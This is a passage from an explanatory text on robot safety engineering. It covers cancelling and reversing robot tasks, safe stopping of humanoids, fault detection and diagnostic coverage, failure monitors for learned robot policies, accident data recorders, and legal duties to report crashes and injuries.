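3. If the server accepts, the status changes to "canceling", and the robot does whatever is needed to end the task properly.
4. The goal ends as "canceled". It can also end as "succeeded", if the robot finishes the task anyway, or as "aborted", if something goes wrong.

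The robot may therefore keep moving for some time after accepting a cancellation. If the nurse cancels the delivery while the robot is halfway through a lift door, the robot should clear the door before it turns back. The nurse's screen should also distinguish "cancel requested" from "canceled". Otherwise, she might think the insulin is on its way back when the server has rejected her request.

ROS 2 provides the statuses but can't define what an orderly end is for a particular task. Designers can work this out by asking, at each step of the task, what would happen if the robot stopped there for an hour. If the delivery robot stopped, the insulin would usually just arrive late, but the consequences can be much worse with other robots.

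When a robot is lifting a patient from a bed into a chair, the right way to cancel depends on how far the transfer has gone. While the patient is still lying on the bed, the robot can let go and back away. Once it has raised her, it has to lower her back onto the bed. When she is closer to the chair than to the bed, the best way to cancel the transfer is probably to finish it. An emergency stop at that point would leave her hanging, so the brakes must hold her weight without power, and the staff need a way to lower her by hand.

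IEC 63310, a standard for robots that help people to live independently, recommends that robots with certain mobility functions should be able "to finish their intended tasks" (quoted in Prather and Keller, 2025, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*). A right to cancel at any time would conflict with this recommendation, unless the robot may first bring the person to a safe position.

A task can also leave a process running after the robot has stopped. If a robot opens a tap to fill a bath and someone presses the emergency stop, the arm stops but the water keeps flowing. At 12 litres a minute, the bath receives another 120 litres in ten minutes. The integrator can connect the stop circuit to a valve that closes when it loses power, but a valve that supplies cooling water may need to stay open when the robot stops.

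Completing a manoeuvre can also be dangerous. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her along the road. Before a robot moves to a safe position, it has to check that its initial assessment of what happened is correct.

### Why robots can seldom undo what they have done

The European Parliament's charter covers undoing actions as well as cancelling them. Its code for engineers describes reversibility as "a necessary condition of controllability" and says robots should have a *reversibility model*, which a robot uses to determine which of its actions are reversible and how to reverse them. Users should be able to undo the last action or a sequence of actions and return to the "good" stage of their work. The charter's licence for designers bars engineers from deploying a robot without safeguarding the reversibility of its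 operation.

The clause reads as if its authors had a word processor in mind. A word processor can restore an earlier version of a text because it has stored that version. A robot cannot store the earlier state of a hospital ward. It may not have noticed where things were, other people may have moved them since, and some changes are permanent. A reversibility model for the delivery robot might look like this:

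| Action | How to reverse it | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Driving to a ward | Drive back, at some cost in time and battery charge | None needed |
| Unlocking the drawer | Lock it again, if nobody has taken anything out | Unlock only for a nurse's badge |
| Handing over insulin on the wrong ward | Staff must find the insulin and return it unused | Check the ward and the patient's name first |
| Knocking over a drip stand | Not possible | Limits on speed and distance |

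Undoing an action becomes harder as time passes. Once a nurse has injected insulin into the wrong patient, nobody can take it out. A doctor can give the patient sugar to compensate for the error, but the patient has still had an injection and needs monitoring for hours.

Even a reversible movement can be dangerous to reverse. The space an arm has just swung through may no longer be empty, so retracing the path requires the same checks as any new movement. If the arm has trapped someone's hand, moving backwards may free the hand or crush it further, depending on how it is caught.

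The charter's claim about controllability is therefore too strong. A driver with good brakes and steering controls a car, even though she can't undo a collision. Taken literally, the licence would ban robots that cut, cook, paint or demolish, and most surgical robots.

The model still helps designers decide where to take extra care. They can have the robot do the reversible parts of a task first and ask for confirmation just before the first irreversible part. The delivery robot's locked drawer works this way, since the pharmacy can recall the insulin until a nurse taps her badge. Asking at every step would be worse, because busy staff would soon start confirming without looking.

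### Robots that fall when they stop

A two-legged robot has to work continuously to stay upright, so it falls if someone cuts its power. Prather and Keller's IEEE study group report gives the average humanoid robot's height as 163 cm and its weight as 66 kg. They note that braking every joint and cutting the power, the conventional safe state for a fixed arm, doesn't necessarily make a humanoid safe.

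By a rough calculation, such a robot releases about 520 joules if its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, compared with the 0.4 joules allowed by the contact limit calculated earlier, using invented figures, for a person and a slow robot. If the joints lock, the robot topples like a pole. A uniform pole of the robot's height, starting 5° from vertical, takes about 1.2 s to reach the floor, and its top is then moving at nearly 7 m/s. A limp robot would crumple closer to its feet, so braking every joint might put people standing further away at greater risk.

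Prather and Keller set out a possible scale for what a robot does after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

- **Level 0:** it cuts the power to everything at once.
- **Level 1:** it uses brakes to absorb its energy.
- **Level 2:** it curls up to make itself smaller and cover its dangerous surfaces, whatever is around it.
- **Level 3:** it looks at its surroundings, then plans and carries out a move to a safe state. A sublevel requires enough reserve power to do this after the main supply has failed.
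- **Level 4:** it always moves in such a way that a sudden collapse would not endanger anyone, for example by leaning away from people.

The scale is only an example for future standards committees, and its higher levels conflict with the reason for giving the stop its own hardware. A simple circuit can apply a brake but can't make a robot kneel. At level 3, the robot depends on its cameras, planner and balance software even though one of them may have failed. Level 4 avoids this by preparing for the collapse in advance, but a robot carrying a box between two people may have no safe direction to fall.

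Distance is a simpler protection. Prather and Keller suggest, as an illustration, a zone around the robot whose radius equals its height, adjusted for its current speed. When someone enters the zone, the robot would stand still with both feet on the ground, ideally in a pose from which it would fall away from the person. For the average humanoid, the zone would extend 1.63 m. But a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.9 m in the 1.2 s a fall takes, so someone who didn't notice the robot falling could start 3.5 m away and still end up under it. The report also mentions physical measures such as air bags, soft surfaces, a low centre of gravity and overhead gantries.

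Engineers usually rate a safety function by how often its parts fail per hour. Prather and Keller argue that this measure suits balance poorly, because a robot can fall over even when every part works, for instance after a hard push. They prefer to measure how often the robot succeeds, and propose tests in which engineers deliberately unbalance it and record its recovery time, impact forces and final pose. Subburaman (2023) surveyed techniques for predicting falls, controlling them and getting up again.

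To be 95% confident that a robot falls in fewer than one stop in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 test stops without a fall. The result would hold only for the floors, loads and pushes they tested.

No published ISO safety standard covers industrial robots of this kind. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, the standard for industrial robots doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, and the standard for personal care robots doesn't apply in factories. ISO is now writing one, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft on which consultation had begun.

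The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, said in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* that the draft defines these robots by behaviour instead of shape because the industry could not agree on what a humanoid is. More than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part, and she expected publication around May 2028. The German standards body DIN says there are also plans to adopt it as a European standard.

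Until then, makers have to produce their own evidence that a walking robot stops safely. The new standard will also apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. A second part, on integrating these robots into complete installations, is to follow. If the hospital replaced its delivery robot with a walking one, neither part would cover it in a corridor full of visitors. ISO refers makers of non-industrial robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots. Prather and Keller found that designers following ISO 13482 are meant to minimise the danger of overturning, but the standard relies on stability tests for wheelchairs, which don't address a robot that balances itself.

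## How a robot detects its own faults and tells people

A robot's safety system can respond only to faults it detects. Suppose one segment of a hospital delivery robot's distance sensor stops working, leaving a blind area. To warn the hospital before someone stands there, the robot has to detect that something is wrong, diagnose the cause, react safely and send a message to someone who can help.

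### Methods of detection

A *watchdog timer* detects a program that has frozen. The program must restart a countdown at short intervals, for example every 0.1 s. If the countdown reaches zero, the watchdog stops the robot. The watchdog must not fail together with the program it monitors. IFA, the research institute of the German accident insurers, therefore rejects watchdogs that exist only as software, and those on the processor's own chip unless the designers have properly separated the watchdog from the processor. A watchdog would not detect the dead segment, because the program still runs on time.

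Designers can also duplicate a channel and compare the results. If two scanners cover the same area and one detects a wall 1.4 m away but the other detects nothing, at least one is wrong. The comparison doesn't show which, so the robot has to act on the shorter distance or stop. A third scanner would allow a majority vote, but IFA describes systems with more than two channels as extremely rare in machinery. Running two copies of a program on one processor generally doesn't help if the processor fails.

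A *plausibility check* tests a reading against what is physically possible. Suppose a dead segment of the robot's distance sensor always reports open space. If the robot's map shows a wall 0.8 m to the left outside the pharmacy, the robot can detect the fault the first time it passes, because open space is impossible there. Such checks need little extra equipment, but they miss wrong readings that are physically possible, such as an empty corridor when someone is standing in it.

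In *model-based detection*, software predicts how a healthy robot would behave and compares the prediction with measurements. The difference is the *residual*. *Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover* (2024), for example, compares a rover's heading and speed with those of a reference model. Because no model is perfect and sensors are noisy, the residual is rarely zero, so designers must choose a threshold above which it counts as a fault. As *A Novel Fault Detection Approach combining Adaptive Thresholding and Fuzzy Reasoning* (2012) explains, a threshold that is too high misses faults and one that is too low causes false alarms.

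*Data-Driven Robot Fault Detection and Diagnosis Using Generative Models* (2023) uses a simple rule that sets the threshold at the mean residual plus a chosen number of standard deviations. Suppose the delivery robot checks its speed once a second, and the residuals of a healthy robot follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s. A threshold of three standard deviations, or 0.06 m/s, would cause a false alarm about every six minutes. A threshold of five, or 0.10 m/s, would cause about eight false alarms in 4,000 hours of driving, but the robot would usually miss a sticking wheel that slowed it by 0.08 m/s for only a second.

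Real noise seldom follows a normal distribution closely. *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (2021) instead uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability of a false alarm whatever the distribution. For a single residual, the probability of being k or more standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/k². But to guarantee a probability of at most one in a million, k must be 1,000, and the delivery robot's threshold would be 20 m/s, twenty times its usual speed. Designers who want a usable threshold have to measure how often large residuals occur in robots without faults.

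The rover's threshold also rises when the commands it receives change quickly, since the model is then more likely to be inaccurate. This prevents false alarms but makes the system less sensitive to faults that appear only during sharp manoeuvres.

### Diagnosis and reaction

An alarm shows that something is wrong but not necessarily what. The 2023 paper on generative models compares components in pairs and treats each disagreement as a conflict that involves at least one faulty component. Suppose the delivery robot measures how fast it is turning with its wheels, a gyroscope and its scanner. If the gyroscope and scanner agree but the wheels disagree with both, a single fault in the wheel sensor would explain both conflicts. It is much less likely that the gyroscope and scanner have both failed in the same way. The software looks for the smallest sets of faults that would explain all the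 conflicts.

Engineers can also prepare diagnoses in advance. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) describes fault trees and expert systems, which apply logical rules while the robot is running. For example, if the scanner and the gyroscope stop sending data at the same time, a rule could identify their shared power supply as the likely cause.

The robot may have to react before the diagnosis is complete. IFA counts a self-test as passed only if the robot both detects the fault and reaches a safe state in time. Reaching a safe state usually means stopping, though the industry association ZVEI has described ways for machines to keep operating after a fault without exposing people to unacceptable risks.

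### Diagnostic coverage

*Diagnostic coverage* measures how good the self-tests are:

diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures

A failure is dangerous if it prevents a safety function from working. If the scanner wrongly reports an obstacle and the robot stops, the failure is safe.

Suppose a maker has 1,000 delivery robots in use, each running 4,000 hours a year, with 2 dangerous failures per million hours (an invented rate). The fleet runs 4 million hours a year and has 8 dangerous failures. Self-tests with 90% coverage would detect 7.2 of these and miss 0.8, or about four every five years. They would miss 3.2 a year at 60% coverage and 0.08 at 99%.

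The calculation weights each part of the robot by how often it fails:

| Part | Dangerous failures per million hours | Coverage | Detected per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor | 1.0 | 99% | 0.99 |
| Controller | 0.6 | 90% | 0.54 |
| Brake | 0.4 | 60% | 0.24 |
| Whole safety function | 2.0 | 88.5% | 1.77 |

Improving the brake test is probably the cheapest way to raise average coverage. Increasing its coverage to 90% would bring the average to 94.5%, while a perfect sensor test would add only half a percentage point.

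Tests also have to run often enough. For a single channel with self-tests, IFA's rule is at least 100 tests for every time the robot needs the safety function. If someone steps in front of the delivery robot once an hour on average, the robot must test the function at least every 36 seconds. Testing a quarter as often would raise the probability of failure by about 10%. Alternatively, the robot can run the test when it needs the function, provided it can still reach a safe state before anyone gets hurt.

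IFA wants these tests to run automatically wherever possible. In its experience, people often don't carry out manual tests properly because they are lazy, under pressure or poorly informed. A hospital that relied on porters to wave a hand in front of every sensor each morning would probably have the same problem.

### From coverage to a performance level

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), better known as ISO 13849-1, assigns each safety function one of five *performance levels*, from a to e, according to how often it fails dangerously. The designers' risk assessment determines which level the function needs. The last column of the table shows how many dangerous failures each level's limits would allow over the fleet's 4 million hours a year.

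| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Dangerous failures a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 40 to 400 |
| b | 3 to 10 | 12 to 40 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 4 to 12 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 0.4 to 4 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.04 to 0.4 |

Without self-tests, the delivery robot's safety function would have 8 dangerous failures a year across the fleet, which corresponds to level c. Self-tests that detect 90% of these failures would leave 0.8 a year undetected, which corresponds to level d. A full calculation would also include failures of the test equipment.

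Coverage isn't enough by itself. The standard combines it with the reliability of the components and with the system's structure, for which it has five categories:

| Category | Structure | Minimum coverage | Highest level attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel | None | b |
| 1 | One channel of well-tried components | None | c |
| 2 | One channel with self-tests | 60% | d |
| 3 | Usually two channels; one fault doesn't disable the function | 60% | e |
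| 4 | Two channels; undetected faults may build up without disabling the function | 99% | e |

The standard measures component reliability as the mean time to a dangerous failure. A rate of 2 dangerous failures per million hours gives a mean of 500,000 hours, or 57 years, which the standard classes as high. This is an average over many components, so one robot's sensor may still fail in its first month. Except in category 4, designers may not use a value above 100 years, since very reliable parts could then make up for a poor structure in the calculation.

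Designers can read the level off a bar chart using the category, the coverage and the reliability. This simplified method rounds coverage down to 0, 60, 90 or 99%. The delivery robot's average of 88.5% therefore counts as only 60%, and the better brake test would look like a bigger improvement on the chart than it really is.

Two channels help most when they fail independently. Suppose the robot has two distance sensors, each with 2 dangerous failures per million hours, and it detects any failure within eight hours. If the failures are independent, both sensors on the same robot would fail within eight hours of each other less than once in 3,900 years across the whole fleet. But steam might fog both sensors, and if both reported a clear corridor, comparing their readings would not reveal the fault. If such common causes account for 2% of each sensor's failures, the fleet has one double failure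 about every six years. At 10%, it has 0.8 a year, no better than the single channel with 90% coverage. IFA warns that a share of 10% almost cancels the benefit of redundancy.

The standard therefore has a checklist of countermeasures, with a maximum of 100 points. Categories 2, 3 and 4 need at least 65. Using different technologies or designs for the two channels earns 20 points, and physically separating their signal paths earns 15.

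### False alarms and fault messages

Frequent self-tests can raise many false alarms even if each check is rarely wrong. A robot that runs one check a second for 4,000 hours a year makes 14.4 million checks. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the robot raises about 14 a year, and the fleet raises 14,400. The self-tests detect 7.2 real dangerous failures across the fleet in the same year, so there are 2,000 false alarms for every true one.

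A hospital with 20 of these robots would have five or six false alarms a week and a true one about every seven years. Staff who dismissed every alarm would almost always be right, but ignoring a true one could lead to an injury. The tendency to stop responding to alarms after too many false ones is called *alarm fatigue*. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), designers must now minimise people's motivation to defeat safety functions. Reducing false alarms is one way to do so.

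Requiring two failed checks in a row would cut false alarms to about one every 70 years across the fleet, if the errors were independent. It would also delay the alarm by one second, in which the robot travels another metre at its usual speed. To avoid this, the robot could slow down after one failed check and alert staff only after two. Dust on a lens would cause many failed checks in a row, so requiring a second failure would not filter out these errors.

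An alarm message should include what the person receiving it needs in order to act. A nurse who reads "Sensor error 37" learns only that something is wrong. A better message would be: "Robot 14 has stopped by the lift on level 2. Its left distance sensor is not working. Take the insulin to ward 6 by hand. Maintenance has been notified." The technician needs different details, such as the error code, the readings that triggered the alarm and the time when the sensor last passed a test. If the diagnosis is uncertain, the message should list the possible causes instead of presenting a guess as fact.

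Experiments with people who are not robot experts suggest that a robot's fault report should include the circumstances of the failure. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020) compared two ways of explaining the failures of a robot that picks up and places objects. An action-based explanation identifies the action that failed, while a context-based one also gives relevant circumstances. People who received context-based explanations were significantly better at choosing how to fix the problem than people who received action-based explanations or none.

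*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) describes a larger test with 30 simulated failures, covering every combination of the objects and six causes. Participants saw animated snapshots of the robot's actions and three views of the final scene. They first had to identify the cause and suggest a solution without help, so the researchers could measure how much explanations improved their answers. However, the explanations were written by hand, and the participants had nothing else to do, whereas a nurse pushing a bed may read only the opening words of a message.

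A good explanation may also prevent the same failure from happening again. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) point out in *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* that people who don't know a robot's abilities can cause it to fail repeatedly in the same way. If a porter keeps overfilling the delivery robot's drawer, the message "drawer too full to lock" will help more than "drawer fault".

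### When nothing is broken

A robot that relies on learned perception or control can make a dangerous mistake even when every component works. In Bricher and Müller's tests, for example, one recognition method failed to detect a person in certain poses. Component failure rates would not include such a mistake.

Most of the usual detection methods would miss a neural network's failure to detect a person. The network delivers its wrong answer on time, so the watchdog does not react. Comparing two copies of the network does not reveal the error, because both make the same mistake. The motors carry out the wrong command accurately, so the measured speed matches the commanded speed. A plausibility check has the best chance of catching the error, for instance if a laser scanner detects something the width of a leg where the camera system has found nobody.

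A safety function could have 99% diagnostic coverage and still fail to protect people its camera system did not detect. DGUV notes that the 2023 edition of the standard contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence.

Researchers have started to build separate monitors for learned controllers (*policies*). *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) defines a monitor as a system that scores how far an attempt differs from successful ones, based on everything the robot has observed and done so far. The monitor raises an alarm when the score first exceeds a threshold. A good monitor raises the alarm early in failed attempts and rarely in successful ones.

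The SAFE method, which *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on, calculates the score from the policy's hidden states, the numbers that pass between the layers of its neural network. Engineers set the threshold using *conformal prediction*. If they record 99 successful attempts and set the threshold so that only four cross it, a new successful attempt has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. The threshold can also change during the task, because a score that is normal while an arm reaches for a cup may be abnormal once the arm should be holding it. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses this kind of threshold to estimate when a failure begins.

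The 5% limit holds only if the new attempts resemble the recorded ones. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) used simulation to test a monitor modelled on SAFE. The target was false alarms in 5% of successful attempts, but the rate on test data was 26.5%. A hospital that changed its lighting or bought new beds might also get more false alarms than it planned for.

### How well the monitors work

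Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, tried to build an alarm that also indicates what is going wrong. They broke a policy's hidden states into thousands of features and kept those that reliably accompanied a recognisable situation, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper about to close". Their monitor, MIND, tracks how long each of these features has been active and how often it switches on and off. If the "gripper about to close" feature comes on while the "gripper near the bowl" feature is still off, the robot is probably about to close its gripper on air.

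Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared MIND with a monitor that used all the hidden states without naming any features. The other monitors they tested included a much simpler one that raises an alarm when the gripper has made no progress for some time. π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT are vision-language-action models.

| Monitor and test | Failures detected | False alarms in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
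| MIND, π0.5 in simulation (Ahmed and colleagues) | 99% | 3% |
| All hidden states, π0.5 in simulation (Ahmed and colleagues) | 95% | 6% |
| MIND's best version, real arm placing a pot and lid on a stove (Ahmed and colleagues) | 8 of 11 | 1 of 8 |
| No-progress alarm, OpenVLA-OFT in simulation (Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues) | 87.9% | 7.25% |
| No-progress alarm, π0.5 in simulation (Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues) | 51.9% | 7.04% |

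The 99% is the share of failures detected in four simulated tasks, after the researchers moved and rotated objects to make 30% of the attempts fail. It does not mean the same as 99% diagnostic coverage. Nobody knows how often a robot at work would meet other kinds of failure. The drop on the real arm may be partly due to the short recordings, because an operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong. In a second task, stacking cups, MIND's best version detected every failure with the second cup and none with the first.

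Even a 3% false alarm rate is high for a working robot. If the delivery robot made two deliveries an hour, such a monitor would raise about 240 false alarms a year, compared with 14 from the hardware checks.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated when acting on such alarms is worthwhile. They assumed that the robot stops, resets and starts again after every alarm, and that a typical successful attempt takes a tenth as long as a reset. For OpenVLA-OFT, detecting a failure early saved an average of 87 steps, or 9% of the time a reset takes. A false alarm wasted about 1.24 times as much time as a reset takes, because it interrupted an attempt that would have succeeded. One false alarm therefore cancelled the savings from nearly 14 detected failures. The no-progress alarm would have saved time overall only if its false-alarm rate had been below 1.01%, but the rate was 7.25%.

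The result depends on the failures in the study causing no damage or injury. In each one, the robot ran out of time. If each failure also did damage equal to the loss from one reset, and every alarm came in time to prevent it, the break-even rate would rise to about 11% by the same method, and the same monitor would be worth using. A maker should therefore set the threshold according to the harm a failure could do, and accept more false alarms from a robot carrying boiling water than from one folding towels.

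The alarm also has to come while someone can still act. The researchers restarted failed simulations from saved moments and found that 14 of 66 OpenVLA-OFT failures contained a point from which the policy still had a reasonable chance of success if it carried on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also release the object, back away and try again. In most of the recoverable failures, the monitors raised the alarm only after the last such point.

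Explaining these failures remains harder than detecting them. MIND gives its record of active features to a language model, which writes a short note for the operator. On the real stove task, the language model identified the right failure in 3 of the 8 cases the researchers could score. It mainly confused a lid the robot had never grasped with one it had grasped but not placed. An operator relying on the note might look for the lid in the wrong place, so for now it would be safer for the robot to report that the attempt looks abnormal, show a picture and ask the operator to check.

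## Recording failures and reporting them to investigators and regulators

A spoken fault message reaches only people near the robot, who may not understand it. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a fictional case in which Rose, an elderly woman with an assistance robot, falls in her kitchen and lies there until a neighbour calls. The robot should have raised the alarm, but it had lost its wireless connection to the hub that linked it to the flat's sensors. It had asked aloud several times for help reconnecting, but Rose probably didn't understand the problem. The investigators learn of these requests only from the robot's data recorder. They recommend that the robot report a lost connection to a maintenance engineer instead.

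Even when staff understand a message, they may never report it outside the hospital. A single hospital sees so few true alarms that it might well blame one on bad luck. On the figures used earlier, the maker's whole fleet would have about seven true alarms a year. If the same part caused most of them, the maker could notice the pattern, but only if the hospitals sent in their reports. Other makers who buy that part would have to hear about the problem from the maker or from a regulator.

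Serious accidents also need someone to investigate them. In 2020, the UK had air accident investigators but no equivalent for robots in homes and public places. Winfield and colleagues doubted that the regulators for care homes and workplaces had the expertise. A family like Rose's therefore depended on the maker's goodwill. Winfield and colleagues knew only from press reports that a security robot in a shopping mall had bruised a child's leg.

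### The ethical black box

Murphy and Woods wanted every robot to carry a recorder to help engineers find faults and to help accident investigators. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, developed the idea in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). They proposed that robots continuously record their sensor readings and internal state, as aircraft do, and called the recorder "ethical" because they thought it would be unethical to leave it out. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) treated what data to record, how often to record it and how to protect privacy as open research questions.

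Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, proposed a format in a draft open standard. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person with contact details, much as the fifth British principle asks. Another gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. All the others contain operating data, which may include:

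- the position each motor should have reached and the position it did reach;
- sensor readings, battery level and wireless signal strength;
- camera images and sound;
- people's commands and the robot's replies;
- the robot's decisions, with a reason for each if it has one.

Nearly all the operating fields are optional, so a maker could comply with a recorder that stores little more than the time.

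By default, the recorder stores motor and short-range sensor data every 2 seconds, a camera image every 10 seconds, and commands as they arrive. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot's driving. An aircraft recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's may hold only 30 seconds.

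Recording sensor data every two seconds is too infrequent for investigating a collision. The delivery robot stops from its usual speed in 1.2 s, so it could hit someone and come to rest between two records. Recording ten times a second would capture the braking and need little extra storage. If a sensor record takes 300 bytes (an invented figure) and an image takes 307,200 bytes, as in the draft's example, an hour of images fills 111 MB. The sensor records would add 0.5 MB an hour at the default rate and 11 MB at the faster one. A 64 GB memory card could still hold data from about seven weeks of the robot's work.

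Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the log. In the draft, each record ends with a non-cryptographic checksum, a number calculated from the record's contents. This reveals accidental damage but not tampering, because anyone who changes a record can calculate a matching checksum. The draft also sets no rules on who may read or copy the data. The maker probably has the easiest access and may be at fault, so an outside body should hold a copy of the data from any serious accident.

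### A mock accident

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of a recorder in a staged accident. Volunteers acted out the accident in Bristol in February 2024 using a powered exoskeleton, a robot worn on the arms to help with lifting. Two other volunteers, who had not watched and knew only the type of robot, then investigated the accident as if it were real.

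In the scenario, Paul, a warehouse worker, gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike. Mike falls, hurts his back and accuses Paul of using the exoskeleton's strength to push him. Paul goes back to work against his manager's advice, without waiting for another supervisor. A box falls on his face and a colleague finds him unconscious. Paul says the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from shielding his face. His manager thinks Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

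The recorder was meant to store 12 values a second, covering the wearer's muscle signals, the exoskeleton's decisions, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. A fault on the day stopped it receiving the muscle signals. The elbow data showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike, but without the muscle signals the investigators had little confidence in this. They were much surer that the exoskeleton had lost power when the box fell, because every value had dropped to zero at that moment. The organisers had indeed disconnected it as part of the scenario.

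The investigators recommended a design that would not freeze under load when the power failed, and an alarm to warn the wearer when muscle sensors failed. They also criticised Paul for working unsupervised. Without the log, they might have accepted the manager's theory and made Paul a moral crumple zone by putting all the blame on him.

Winfield and colleagues called the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power loss, but a broken recorder could also have produced them. The team later recognised this problem and recommended a "heartbeat", a regular record that the robot is switched on and working. The investigators found the data hard to interpret without an expert on exoskeletons. They thought they should have looked at the data before interviewing the witnesses, but warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it covers only part of what happened. Nobody investigated the same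 accident without the log, so the trial does not establish how much the recorder improved the findings.

The earlier framework that included Rose's case uses *why-because analysis*, developed by Peter Ladkin and colleagues, to combine logs with testimony. Investigators list what happened and what should have happened but didn't. They count one event as a cause of another only if the second would not have happened without the first.

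Rose's case has two outcomes to explain, the fall and the missing alarm. The robot did not cause the fall. It failed to raise the alarm for several reasons:

- It was too far away to hear her.
- A cleaner's disinfectant had damaged its sensors.
- Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet.
- The flat's sensors could not reach the robot because the connection to the hub was down.

The bracelet also worked through the hub, so it would not have helped even if Rose had been wearing it. Applied strictly, the test therefore rules out the forgotten bracelet as a cause. The investigators still recommended that the robot remind Rose to wear it, which is sensible because the hub may be working the next time she falls.

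### Levels of transparency

IEEE 7001 is a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, described the draft, which grades a system from 0 to 5 separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. The published version, IEEE 7001-2021, also has five levels for each group, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. In the draft, the levels for accident investigators were as follows, each including the ones below it:

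| Level | What the maker provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A log in an open or industry-standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

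The investigators of the mock accident asked for the kind of tool that level 5 requires. In one of the draft's worked examples, level 3 is enough for a hospital cleaning robot because it has few behaviours and does not learn. On that reasoning, a delivery robot that learned to cut the corner near the pharmacy would need level 4.

Level 4 is difficult for a robot controlled by a neural network. The robot's maker can log the instruction, the camera image and the resulting movement, but the network doesn't produce a reason for the movement as an intermediate step. A language model could write an explanation afterwards, but that explanation might be wrong, as MIND's notes on failed robot tasks often were. Logs should therefore keep such explanations separate from the measurements.

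A system needs to reach level 1 for only one group to comply with the draft standard. A robot with a user manual but no recorder would comply, so a hospital should ask what level the robot reaches for each group instead of relying on a claim of compliance. The standard is also voluntary, although the EU's Machinery Regulation will make some logging compulsory.

### Who has to report what

A recorder helps only if someone learns of the accident and asks for the data. The table compares three legal duties to report.

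| | US crash-reporting order | US workplace-injury rule | Article 73 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Named vehicle makers, equipment makers and operators | The employer | The provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its maker |
| **Trigger** | Certain crashes on public roads with the automation in use up to 30 seconds before | A worker's death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
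| **Deadline** | 5 days for serious crashes; the 15th of the next month for lesser ones | 8 hours for a death, 24 hours for the rest | 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for the disruption of infrastructure or a widespread breach |
| **Recipient** | The federal road safety regulator | The workplace safety regulator, OSHA | The national market surveillance authority |
| **Publicity** | Public, apart from three fields that companies may ask to keep confidential | OSHA publishes data on severe injuries | No general duty to publish reports |
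| **In force?** | Yes, until April 2028 | Yes | Not yet in practice |
| **Ordinary robots?** | No | Yes, if a worker is hurt | Only those whose AI counts as high-risk |

The US crash-reporting order, issued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers self-driving vehicles and cars with driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a human supervises. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash is serious if someone dies or goes to hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an air bag inflates. A crash involving a self-driving vehicle is also serious if any vehicle is towed. The order applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company cannot avoid reporting by having its software switch off just before impact. Late, incomplete or false reports can cost a company up to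 $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Until 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that this deadline forced them to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, while the regulator often took several days to follow up. Companies also tended to contact NHTSA immediately about particularly noteworthy crashes. Ending the one-day deadline, together with other cuts, reduced the estimated time spent on reporting from 31,319 to 19,208 hours a year.

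One of those cuts removed the monthly report in which a company confirmed that it had nothing to disclose. That report had let NHTSA distinguish a company without crashes from one that had failed to report them. In May 2026, NHTSA was seeking approval to collect crash reports for another three years. It has also planned a rule that would make the order permanent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*.

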